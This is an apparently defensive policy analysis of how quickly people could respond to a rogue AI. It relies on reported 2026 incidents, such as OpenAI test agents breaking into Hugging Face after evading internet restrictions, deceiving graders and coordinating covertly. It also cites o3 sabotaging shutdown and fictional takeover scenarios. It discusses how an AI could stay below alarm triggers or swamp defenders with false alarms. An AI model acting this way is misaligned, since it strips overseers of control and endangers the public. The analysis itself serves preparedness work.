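The thresholds differ in what remains possible afterwards. The table assumes that an AI has crossed one threshold and none of the others.

| Threshold | What nobody can undo | What people can still recover | Price of recovery | Step that would make the loss permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent compute | The spread of the AI's weights to places that nobody can inspect | Control of the world's computers, with perhaps a few weak copies still hidden | Long searches, and possibly a cloud shutdown that costs billions | The copies gain enough power to defeat every response that people would accept |
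| Money and human helpers | Money already spent, secrets already revealed, and harm that helpers have already done | Many of the accounts, and the cooperation of people whom the AI deceived or threatened | Constant investigations, protection for witnesses, and perhaps concessions to a government that shelters the AI | Helpers or a friendly government can block every response that would work, and nobody can remove them |
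| Release of a pathogen | The deaths, lasting illness and, in many cases, the pathogen's presence in the world | Most lives if protection arrives in time, and human government even after very heavy losses | Isolation, masks, vaccines and years of economic damage | The AI takes control while people are too weak to resist or kills the survivors, or the pathogen is a mirror organism that spreads through ecosystems |
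| Control of critical infrastructure | Deaths during outages, and the knowledge of retired workers who trained nobody | Human operation of power, water and networks | Blackouts, shortages and years of retraining, all of which backups can reduce | Removal becomes more harmful than any society will accept, and people lose the means to reduce that harm |
| No need for people | Workers' ability to stop the AI by refusing to work | Human control, if people can still destroy or disconnect its machines and power supply | Possibly a war, with severe damage to systems that people also need | The AI eliminates every rival that could stop it and every way for people to organise against it |

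## How the chosen threshold changes the time left to respond

What people can still recover depends on whether they act before the AI crosses the threshold, so the time they need to act matters. Several incidents in 2026, in which AI agents entered organisations' systems without permission, provide real dates for measuring that time. None of the agents was trying to take over the world, but people still had to notice them, work out what was happening and stop it.

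### The attack on Hugging Face

On 11 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. On 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

The response time depends on which event the count starts from, and other starting points are just as defensible. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, its agents had been getting around their restrictions since the spring, so the count could also start then.

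| Event that starts the clock | Date | Days until 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| An agent in training tries to get around its lack of internet access, and fails | 8 May | 73 |
| Agents reach the internet without permission, and a team at OpenAI sees some of this at about the same time | 26 May | 55 |
| A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the test need not stop | 27 June | 23 |
| Agents reach the internet again, after OpenAI has tried to fix the problem | 8 July | 12 |
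| The break-in at Hugging Face begins | 11 July | 9 |

OpenAI had noticed some of the activity well before the attack. After the June alert, staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded an internal service, responders found that the agents had taken control of it. They shut the service down and made repairs, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. Incident managers did not yet understand that the agents were communicating with each other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these events as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

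OpenAI identified its own agents as the source of the attack partly by luck. On 17 July OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer, had asked whether the attack affected its data. Three days later it found Hugging Face login details among files its agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the attack. Simon Willison (2026) discusses this in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

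The end of the response is also hard to date. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, about five and a half hours after a new alert. It stopped all training and use of the main model involved on 25 July, then found one more version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July. By that measure the response took 18 days.

### Why nine days is too long, and too short

A prepared defender could have responded much faster. OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the attack, and once it took an alert seriously, it began stopping the tests within hours. The AI Security Institute stopped its misbehaving agents within an hour of the first alert. Hugging Face also lost time because the break-in happened over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

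Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that it says would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so it had to switch to a freely available model on its own computers. A defender who had already tested such a model would have avoided that delay.

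Against a real rogue AI, however, nine days could be far too optimistic. In this case, the models ran on OpenAI's computers, which the company could switch off, and the two companies cooperated as soon as they shared what they knew. OpenAI also found little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers, though they did try to deceive the automated graders of their tests.

The attack may also have faded partly on its own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators don't know why so many ended at once. If the runs had continued, the agents might have done much more before 20 July.

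The agents moved quickly while they were active. METR counted about 1,200 agents on a message board that they weren't supposed to have. More than 50 had joined within hours of the first message on 8 July, and about 700 were taking part in the attack by the afternoon of 11 July. OpenAI had launched all of these agents, so the figures show how fast agents that are already running can organise, not how fast an AI can copy itself. According to Willison's timeline, the agents went from one Hugging Face machine to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

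OpenAI's dates come from its own account. METR investigated the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI's investigation was outside METR's remit. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters story by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, reported that OpenAI noticed the hack only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them.

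### Delays of months

Other incidents took longer to come to light. AI agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, on 18 June 2026, and nobody told the government until 10 September, 84 days later. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached outside organisations during tests since April, a delay of 91 to 120 days from the first breach, depending on when in April it happened.

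These figures are based on when someone told the affected organisation or the public, which can be much later than when the developer noticed. A company that stops an agent on the first day but stays silent for three months has a response time of one day. A legal reporting deadline could shorten the delay in telling others without helping anyone notice sooner. But telling the government only starts its own response, so the 84 days understate the time until it has checked and repaired its systems.

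The nine-day and 84-day figures are therefore best treated as test cases, one for a defender who already has good records and a cooperative partner, and the other for a defender who learns of the problem late. Neither is an estimate of how long people would need against a capable AI that wanted to survive.

### Decisions that wait for a name

For four of the nine days, the Hugging Face attack was public but nobody knew who was behind it. Not knowing who is responsible delays a company's repairs and can keep a government from making any decision, as RAND found in its Robot Insurgency exercise.

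Each run lasted two hours, needed no preparation, and had 11 to 14 players acting as presidential advisers in a near future much like the present. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, power and water across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who launched it. In the second turn, one game week later, officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control were responsible and are spreading worldwide, taking over factories. The agents' motives are unknown.

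In the first turn, the players' best response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to mobilise forces to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The United States could hardly threaten China while asking for its help, so Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe these responses as mutually exclusive.

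Other decisions stalled because the players didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, whether the government could shut down only those, or how much harm emergency measures would do. They favoured more aggressive action because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. In two runs they discussed what to ask of the public, and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous robots themselves, because people might also wreck machines needed for the response.

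The players found some actions worth taking whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of infrastructure and military communications. They also wanted plans for disabling dangerous robots and vehicles. In a rogue AI scenario, these actions can start sooner than the others because nobody has to identify the attacker first. Players in all four runs also wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up by both sides before any crisis.

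The exercise can't show how long identification would take, because the designers gave players the answer after one game week. The players also didn't have to carry out their recommendations. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts filled the rest. One run had only one official. Smith and colleagues also made small changes to the scenario between runs. The results are most useful as a list of decisions that someone would face. By the second turn, many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively. If they were right, the time to respond had run out within the week, before anyone knew which response to choose.

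### Three fictional takeovers

No AI has taken over a country, so estimates of the time left to respond come largely from fiction. The dates in the three stories below are their writers' assumptions, not evidence of how fast events would happen.

*How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, by Joshua Clymer, follows an AI called U3. A company trains it in the first half of 2025, and by October it writes almost all of the company's code. U3 defeats the company's oversight, lets spies steal it, and also slips unnoticed onto the internet through an insecure server. It recruits and vaccinates criminal groups and cults, and provokes a conflict between the United States and China. In June 2026 it releases pathogens, including a mirror organism, in 30 major cities. It then offers the survivors vaccines and resistant crops if they surrender, and defeats the remaining resistance by the end of the year.

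The pace of Clymer's scenario depends on U3 keeping access to its developer's computers throughout. The escaped copies work with the version still inside the company, which keeps improving on hardware that an escaped AI would ordinarily lack. The scenario also assumes that U3 can design weapons mostly in simulation, that advanced robots exist, and that its human recruits can build an industrial base faster than the survivors can.

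*Scale Was All We Needed, At First* has a much shorter timeline. On 26 December, the head of a fictionalised Google DeepMind announces that its most advanced AI has escaped. The AI, which calls itself ALICE, commits fraud, makes threats and attacks public infrastructure. Riots break out, and some people begin to worship it. By New Year it is making demands of the US president. Events move this fast because ALICE is already very capable on the first day and has no wish to hide. The timeline doesn't depend on ALICE improving itself after its escape.

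Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World* is the fastest scenario. The AI, Clippy, raises money through a cryptocurrency scheme, rents computers despite identity checks, and takes over a billion devices. Governments order the internet shut down, but only the companies that obey go offline. This causes a global recession while most of the smaller networks keep running. Clippy wipes out humanity with self-replicating nanomachines within a month of its arrival. The story assumes that an AI can train itself very efficiently on a vast number of scattered devices, the hardest step on today's hardware, and that it can turn intelligence into physical machines almost at once.

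Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* makes the opposite assumptions. In its scenario, weak AIs leak onto the internet, everyone knows about them, and shortages of data and computing power hold back stronger ones. Rogue AIs are only one of many causes of the upheaval that follows.

The next table subtracts the nine-day and 84-day response times from the time available in the first three stories. Starting Clymer's count on 1 October 2025 is a judgment call, because nobody in the story sees the AI leave.

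| Story (fiction) | Event that closes the window | Window | Margin with 9 days | Margin with 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scale Was All We Needed* | ALICE makes demands of the president | 6 days | −3 | −78 |
| *It Looks Like You're Trying* | Human extinction | 30 days at most | +21 | −54 |
| *How AI Might Take Over* | Pathogen release, taken as 1 June | 243 days | +234 | +159 |
| *How AI Might Take Over* | End of human resistance, taken as 31 December | 456 days | +447 | +372 |

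The positive margins are useful only if people notice the AI and can stop it. The defenders in Clymer's story would have months to spare if they noticed U3, but they don't. The 21-day margin against Clippy assumes that people have an action that would work.

### One scenario against every threshold

Clymer's story is the most useful one to work through because it covers the longest period. The last two dates in the table below come from it. The others are invented, and they assume that the number of escaped copies starts at one and doubles every 15 days. This is far slower than copying in the laboratory, to allow for the removal of some copies and a shortage of suitable machines.

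The hypothetical AI gets its first outside copy on day 1. On day 30 it reaches four copies and has money and human helpers. At 64 copies it starts taking over critical infrastructure, which takes ten days. The end of human resistance is a proxy for the day when the AI no longer needs people, though the two might not coincide.

| Threshold | Day crossed | Source of the date | Margin with 9 days | Margin with 84 days |
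|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent compute | 1 | Invented | −8 | −83 |
| Money and human helpers | 30 | Invented | +21 | −54 |
| Control of critical infrastructure | 100 | Invented | +91 | +16 |
| Release of a pathogen | 243 | Clymer's fiction | +234 | +159 |
| No need for people | 456 | Clymer's fiction | +447 | +372 |

Defenders who take nine days to respond are late only if the first outside copy is the point of no return. Defenders who take 84 days are also too late to stop the AI from getting money and helpers, and they respond just over two weeks before the infrastructure threshold. Measured from the first outside copy, their response is 83 days late, but under another definition it is more than a year early.

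A margin in days doesn't show how much harder the response has become. Defenders who act on day 9 face one or two copies. By day 84 there are about 49, some presumably in places where a call to a cloud company can't remove them. An action that would have worked in the first week may no longer be enough, and defenders would then have to move on to Gruetzemacher's more disruptive responses, which also take longer to authorise. Assuming a fixed response time therefore makes the defenders' position look better than it is, increasingly so at later thresholds.

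### Thresholds crossed out of order

The table lists the thresholds in the order that seems natural, from escape to self-sufficiency, but an AI need not cross them in that order. U3 leaves its developer with the help of spies, so it has human helpers before it has its own computers. ALICE attacks infrastructure within days, perhaps while it is still trying to get the computing power, money and influence it may want from the president.

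The agents in the Hugging Face attack also skipped steps. They got into another company's production systems while their models ran entirely on OpenAI's computers, and they had no income. Defenders watching only for stolen model weights or suspicious payments would have missed the attack. An electricity company can also become dependent on an AI that has never escaped.

Order matters because defenders need to respond before the first disaster. Suppose the AI in the worked scenario recruits someone with a laboratory early on, which moves the pathogen release from day 243 to day 60. Defenders who need 84 days would be 24 days too late to stop the release. They would still have 16 days to spare on infrastructure and 372 on self-sufficiency, but neither margin would help the people infected.

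Crossing a late threshold doesn't prove that the AI has crossed the earlier ones. An AI that has shut down a city's water might still be running in one building, with no money and no other copies. Defenders who assumed the worst might choose a far more destructive response than they needed. Without a good investigation, overreacting in this way is as easy as waiting too long.

### Detection, growth and stealth

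Splitting the 84 days into parts shows which matters most. Suppose the AI gives its first visible sign on day 30, when it has four copies, people take another 45 days to recognise what the sign means, and they need nine more to decide and act. A 45-day delay is plausible, since OpenAI took 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access to connect its agents with the attack.

Let $d$ be the time the AI takes to double. Let $k$ be the number of doublings it needs for a threshold, and $p$ the days of further work, such as building something in a laboratory, that more copies can't speed up. If the first sign comes after $m$ doublings, recognising it takes $\ell$ days and acting takes $a$ days, then

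$$\text{margin} = (k-m)\,d + p - \ell - a.$$

For infrastructure, $k$ is 6, $m$ is 2 and $p$ is 10, so the margin is $4 \times 15 + 10 - 45 - 9 = 16$ days, as before. To match Clymer's dates, the pathogen threshold needs 64 copies, the same as infrastructure, but 153 days of further work. The last threshold needs 1,024 copies and 306 days. Each row of the next table changes only one assumption.

| Change | Independent compute | Money and helpers | Infrastructure | Pathogen | No need for people |
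|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −83 | −54 | +16 | +159 | +372 |
| Recognising the sign takes 90 days instead of 45 | −128 | −99 | −29 | +114 | +327 |
| Copies double every 7.5 days instead of 15 | −68 | −54 | −14 | +129 | +312 |
| Each copy is half as visible | −98 | −69 | +1 | +144 | +357 |
| Each copy is a hundredth as visible | −183 | −154 | −84 | +59 | +272 |

Doubling the time it takes to recognise the sign shortens the time left to respond by 45 days at every threshold. At the first four, no other doubling or halving shortens it as much. Faster growth shortens it by 30 days for infrastructure and the pathogen, and by 60 days for the last threshold, where defenders have the most time anyway. Faster growth makes no difference for money and helpers, because the AI reaches that threshold just as it becomes visible. For independent compute, it gives defenders more time, because the sign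 appears sooner.

This ranking follows partly from the invented numbers. If people recognised the sign within ten days, doubling that delay would use up only ten more days. Another result depends less on those numbers: the growth rate affects the time left only between the first sign and the threshold. If an AI hides well enough to cross a threshold before it is noticeable, growing slowly helps it stay unnoticed for longer.

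Halving each copy's visibility leaves defenders only 15 fewer days to respond. But there is no obvious limit to how far an AI could reduce its visibility, whereas defenders can shorten the recognition delay by at most 45 days. At a hundredth of the original visibility, defenders go from having 16 days to spare at the infrastructure threshold to being 84 days late.

In the extreme case, the AI gives no sign at all until it crosses the threshold. The doublings and the laboratory work then drop out of the formula, because the clock that defenders can see starts when the window closes. The margin becomes

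$$-(\ell + a) = -54 \text{ days}$$

for every threshold, whether the window lasted one day or 456. If people recognised what had happened instantly, they would still be nine days late. For a pathogen they would be later than that, since someone would first have to notice the outbreak. Clymer's defenders are in roughly this position. His eight months before the release are useless to them because nobody knows that an AI has escaped.

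Reuters reported in *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face from 13 May, and that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found the evidence in September, about 17 weeks later. OpenAI said it had already disclosed the May event, but researchers told Reuters that the activity went beyond what OpenAI's August report described. They saw no evidence that the probing had led to a break-in. According to Reuters, OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them publicly. Response times taken from known incidents are therefore too short on average, because they leave out incidents that nobody has started responding to.

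## Where to set the alarm

Defenders who wait to see an AI cross a threshold are late by their whole response time. They need an alarm, an earlier, detectable event they have chosen in advance as the signal to respond. It must come at least one full response time before the threshold. In the worked scenario, the AI gains control of critical infrastructure on day 100, and defenders take 54 days to recognise a sign and act on it, so the alarm has to sound by day 46. If they have already agreed what the sign means and need only the last nine of those days, it can sound as late as day 91.

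If the point of no return is the AI's first copy outside its developer's computers, even a nine-day response needs an alarm nine days before the escape. That alarm has to react to something the AI does while still on those computers, such as tampering with a monitor or looking for a way onto the internet. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstep their permissions, so most of these alarms would be false.

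### How many alarms are false

Suppose that a company runs 100,000 tests of its agents and that in one of them the agent really tries to escape. A monitor catches 95 percent of real attempts and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless runs. It raises about 1,000 alerts, and the chance that any one of them is real is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.1\%.$$

The monitor is fairly accurate, but real attempts are so rare that even if it wrongly flagged only one harmless run in 1,000, it would still raise about 100 false alerts for each real one. Whether an alert that is almost certainly false deserves a response depends on how burdensome the response is.

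### When acting is worth the cost

A simple rule is to act when

$$p \times B > C,$$

where $p$ is the probability of catastrophe if nobody acts, $B$ is the loss that acting would prevent, and $C$ is the cost of acting. Dividing by $B$ gives the lowest probability that justifies a response, $C/B$.

In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost $20 trillion and each response stops it half the time, so $B$ is $10 trillion.

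| Response | Cost | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating one data centre for a day | $10 million | 1 in a million |
| Cutting off a cloud region for a week | $20 billion | 1 in 500 |
| Shutting down national networks | $2 trillion | 1 in 5 |

The alert from the monitor had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real. If one real escape attempt in 100 would end in catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000. That is easily high enough to justify isolating the data centre, but far too low to justify either of the other responses. Isolating it after all 1,000 alerts would cost $10 billion, which is worth spending under the rule. The company would still refuse, because the data centre would be offline for almost three years. It would look for something smaller to switch off, such as the single test that raised the alert.

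*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that leaders should treat the worst outcome as a national security priority even if its probability is only 5 percent. At that probability, the rule supports cutting off a cloud region in this example but not shutting down national networks.

The threshold in the last row depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the loss is $555 trillion, the highest value marked on Stix and colleagues' graph, shutting down national networks becomes worthwhile at a probability of 0.7 percent instead of 20 percent. If extinction is infinitely bad, the rule justifies a shutdown at any probability above zero, which would mean shutting down after every scare. One way to avoid this is to count the catastrophes that the response might cause. An electromagnetic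 pulse that could start a nuclear war, for example, has an enormous loss on both sides of the inequality.

Careful judges could also easily differ by a factor of 100 in their estimates of $p$. This hardly matters when deciding whether to isolate a data centre, since the estimates may all be far above the threshold of one in a million, but it determines whether shutting down the country's networks is justified. Officials can therefore agree to isolate a data centre without settling how dangerous the AI is, but they need to settle that before they can agree to shut down the networks.

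### Keeping options open

The rule treats the choice as now or never. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that such a comparison can undervalue the reversible choice when the other is irreversible. They considered a natural area that could be developed now or later but couldn't be turned back into wilderness afterward. If people expect to learn more about what the area is worth, preserving it has an extra value, now often called option value, because they can use what they learn to decide.

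Letting an AI reach a point of no return is irreversible, like developing land, which is a reason to act early, even on weak evidence. But a national shutdown is also irreversible, because people die in it, and defenders who wait keep the option of avoiding one.

The numbers show how this can go either way. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 30 percent. Shutting down national networks now prevents $10 trillion of losses if the danger is real, so the expected gain is

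$$0.3 \times 10 - 2 = 1 \text{ trillion dollars.}$$

The simple rule says to act. Now suppose that investigators will know within a week whether the danger is real. Defenders who wait spend the $2 trillion only if it is. If a shutdown a week later still works 40 percent of the time, it prevents $8 trillion, and the expected gain from waiting is

$$0.3 \times (8 - 2) = 1.8 \text{ trillion dollars.}$$

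Waiting is better unless the delay lets the AI spread so far that the later shutdown works less than about 27 percent of the time. If it works only 20 percent of the time, the gain falls to $0.6 trillion and acting now is better.

Waiting helps defenders only if investigators learn something in the meantime. Isolating a data centre is attractive because it can slow the AI while the investigation continues, and switching the machines back on reverses most of the disruption. But isolation works only while the AI is still inside, so an alarm that sounds after the AI escapes comes too late for the least disruptive response, even if the point of no return is months away.

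### What companies must report

Some laws already require AI companies to report dangerous incidents to governments. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

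The text of the Californian law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the RAISE text published by the New York State Senate define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or the weights leave the company, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The laws define such a risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
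- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The first three apply only after someone has suffered harm. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that governments need these reports so they can intervene before an incident becomes a catastrophe. A report of one death could still serve that purpose. But if an AI copied itself to rented servers and hurt nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the AI had used deception while escaping and the danger had clearly grown.

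Both laws also cover only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The Qwen model that copied itself across four countries in Palisade's experiment is almost certainly too small to be covered. California encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it.

The reporting deadlines differ more than the definitions. California gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York gives 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

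Companies that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice promise a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on severity, and updates every four weeks until they resolve it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that the 15-day limit covers serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The two-day limit applies when a model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so the shortest deadline starts after some of the damage is permanent.

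The Code's five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is closer to an alarm for independent compute. The Code's definitions, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, count a model transferring its own weights out of secure storage as exfiltration. Such an escape would presumably be a serious breach, so the company would have to report it even if nobody was hurt.

### Deadlines against the worked scenario

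The worked scenario shows how much the reporting deadlines help if only a government can take effective action. The AI gives its first visible sign on day 30. Its developer recognises the sign on day 75 and reports it at the deadline, and the government takes nine days to decide and act. The infrastructure threshold falls on day 100.

| Reporting rule | Deadline | Day the government hears | Days to spare |
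|---|---|---|---|
| California, most incidents | 15 days | 90 | 1 |
| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 80 | 11 |
| New York, most incidents | 3 days | 78 | 13 |
| California and New York, imminent danger to life | 1 day | 76 | 15 |

The entire 14-day gap between the top and bottom rows comes from the legal deadlines, and a company that reports slowly in California leaves the government almost no time to spare. But no deadline can help with the first outside copy, or with the money and helpers the AI acquired on day 30. In one of the fictional takeovers, ALICE is making demands of the president after six days, so a 15-day deadline would be too long even if the company discovered the escape at once.

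All these clocks start when the company discovers the incident or learns enough to suspect it, so they would not shorten the 45 days it took to recognise the sign. New York's standard could help a little, because a company can't keep the clock from starting simply by declining to reach a conclusion. According to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission also wants companies to record possible early signs of a serious incident, since they could otherwise lose this information before they notice the incident. Good records would help companies recognise such signs faster.

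The attack on Hugging Face shows how much it matters when the reporting clock starts. It's unclear whether either state's definition would cover the attack, since nobody was hurt and the agents were in a test. If it did, and the clock had started on 20 July, when OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents, the deadline would have been 4 August in California and 23 July under New York's rule, which was not yet in force. If the clock had started with the alert of 27 June, the deadlines would have been 12 July and 30 June. The break-in began on 11 July, so the Californian report could have arrived a day after it began and the New York one 11 days before. But staff had judged that the test could continue, so it would be hard to show that they had discovered an incident.

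A report also reaches few of the people who might need it. California's emergency office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government, but the reports are exempt from public records requests. The law does not list other companies as recipients, so an organisation like Hugging Face would still depend on the developer to warn it.

### Red lines on self-replication

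The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed red lines in Beijing in March 2024. One is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Drawing the line there assumes that the danger lies at or before the point where an AI gains independent compute. This red line could also trigger an alarm earlier than any of the laws, because a developer can test whether a model can copy itself before the model tries to escape.

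The red line has already had problems as an alarm. Palisade's researchers arguably approved their whole chain of copies when they started it, so the copying itself may not have crossed the line. But if the line concerns what a model is able to do, a freely available model crossed it in a laboratory by May 2026, and nothing followed. The Beijing statement doesn't say who should respond to a crossing or how quickly.

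A red line can still be a useful prohibition for developers. But if people cross it without consequences, the next crossing will attract less attention, even if the next model is far more capable.

### Warning levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a scale modelled on official warning systems such as Britain's terrorism threat levels. It tracks seven kinds of behaviour: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift from intended behaviour.

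| Level | What observers see |
|---|---|
| 0 | None of the behaviours |
| 1 | The behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in systems people actually use, or several studies that point to the same behaviour |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several uses, or two behaviours together |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment and measurable harm |
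| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and harm is spreading at scale |

The scale includes a line beyond which systems "cannot be restored to safe states without destructive measures". Under the definition, this line is a point of no return only if defenders refuse to take those measures. The scale doesn't link it to any of the five thresholds. An AI might reach the line by spreading to too many computers or by becoming essential to a power grid.

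An alarm set at Levels 1 to 3 can go off before anyone is hurt, which is the scale's main advantage over the reporting laws. But the lowest levels have already been reached. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say that all seven behaviours have appeared in experiments, research and products. They cite a test by Palisade in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage but did not eliminate it in some models. They also cite a study that found security flaws in about 12 percent of more than 7,700 files of AI-written code, which they count as pursuit of the wrong goal because the models learned to complete code without making it secure. A warning system that treats careless programming and resistance to shutdown as signs of the same danger will raise many false alarms.

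Another weakness of the scale is that a single incident can fit two levels. In the AI Security Institute's July incident, an agent pressured a volunteer to accept malicious code. This happened during an exercise, which suggests level 1, but the agent was acting on the live internet and concealing what it did, which suggests level 4. Two officials using the same scale could therefore disagree about whether to worry.

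Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level. They acknowledge that by level 4 an AI may already be widely used, and that at the most dangerous levels there may be too little time to contain a problem after detecting it. Their scale has no deadlines, and they leave specific countermeasures to later papers.

### No agreed trigger for an emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., RAND, July 2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no agreement among governments and companies on which abilities are dangerous or which warning signs are best.

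Detection depended mostly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may behave differently in tests than in real use, and almost nobody can monitor a model that anyone can download and modify. The report warned that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices it, which is the situation in the worked scenario from day 30.

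SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which came later, partly follow RAND's advice to consider mandatory reporting. Each law requires a state office to review the reports it receives, but a larger gap remains because neither specifies which reports should start an emergency response or what that response should be. In the table above, the government needs nine days partly because it has to work this out.

### Arguments for and against early alarms

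The case for early alarms is that the least disruptive options disappear first. After OpenAI's alert on 27 June, stopping one test would have disrupted the company very little. By 25 July it had to stop all training and use of the main model involved. An early alarm also leaves time to find out whether it was false and, if so, to undo the response.

One argument against a highly sensitive alarm is that staff may not be able to investigate every alert. Suppose a company's monitor catches 95 percent of escapes but raises 1,000 alerts. If the staff can investigate only 200 of them properly and can't tell in advance which are promising, their chance of catching a real escape is 19 percent. A less sensitive monitor that catches 70 percent of escapes and wrongly flags one harmless run in 1,000 would raise only about 100 alerts. The staff could investigate all of them and would catch a real escape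 70 percent of the time, more than three times as often.

Software can get around this by pausing every flagged test automatically, so the pause doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Someone still has to decide when to restart the test, though, and staff under pressure to restart quickly could wear out in the same way.

False alarms can also make people doubt the danger itself. Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions of loss of control encourage people to raise alarms about events that fall well short of it, which could make the threat look speculative. A bill that two US senators introduced in September 2025 would use a broad definition, counting a system as out of control if it operated beyond its intended scope, which ordinary software does every day. But the bill uses it to tell a government department what to evaluate, and a broad definition does less harm there than it would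 in an emergency alarm.

The other main objection is that a government that can cut off networks whenever an alarm sounds has a reason to raise false alarms. Egypt's government cut most of the country off from the internet for about five days in early 2011, during mass protests against it. A rogue AI would be a convenient excuse for a similar shutdown, because outsiders would find it hard to check whether the AI existed. Companies might also exaggerate a danger to get a rival's model shut down.

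This is a strong objection to allowing a ruinous response to an early alarm, but a much weaker one to early alarms in general, because isolating a data centre for a day would do little to silence an opposition movement. A law could let early signs trigger only limited measures that expire within days, and require stronger evidence and approval from a court or legislature for anything larger. However, an AI that had escaped the limited measures would keep spreading while a legislature debated.

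A rogue AI would also respond to the alarm. If the trigger is public, a capable AI can stay just below it, as Volt Typhoon did by doing almost nothing for years. It could also set off false alarms until defenders ignored them, or provoke a shutdown that hurt people more than the AI. Defenders can keep some triggers secret, but secret triggers are harder for courts and voters to check and so easier to abuse.

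Companies can test how their staff handle alarms without waiting for a real escape. RAND recommends regular exercises for AI developers, and a company could plant staged escape attempts among its ordinary alerts and count how many its staff catch. If staff miss most of these, the company can raise fewer alerts or hire more people.
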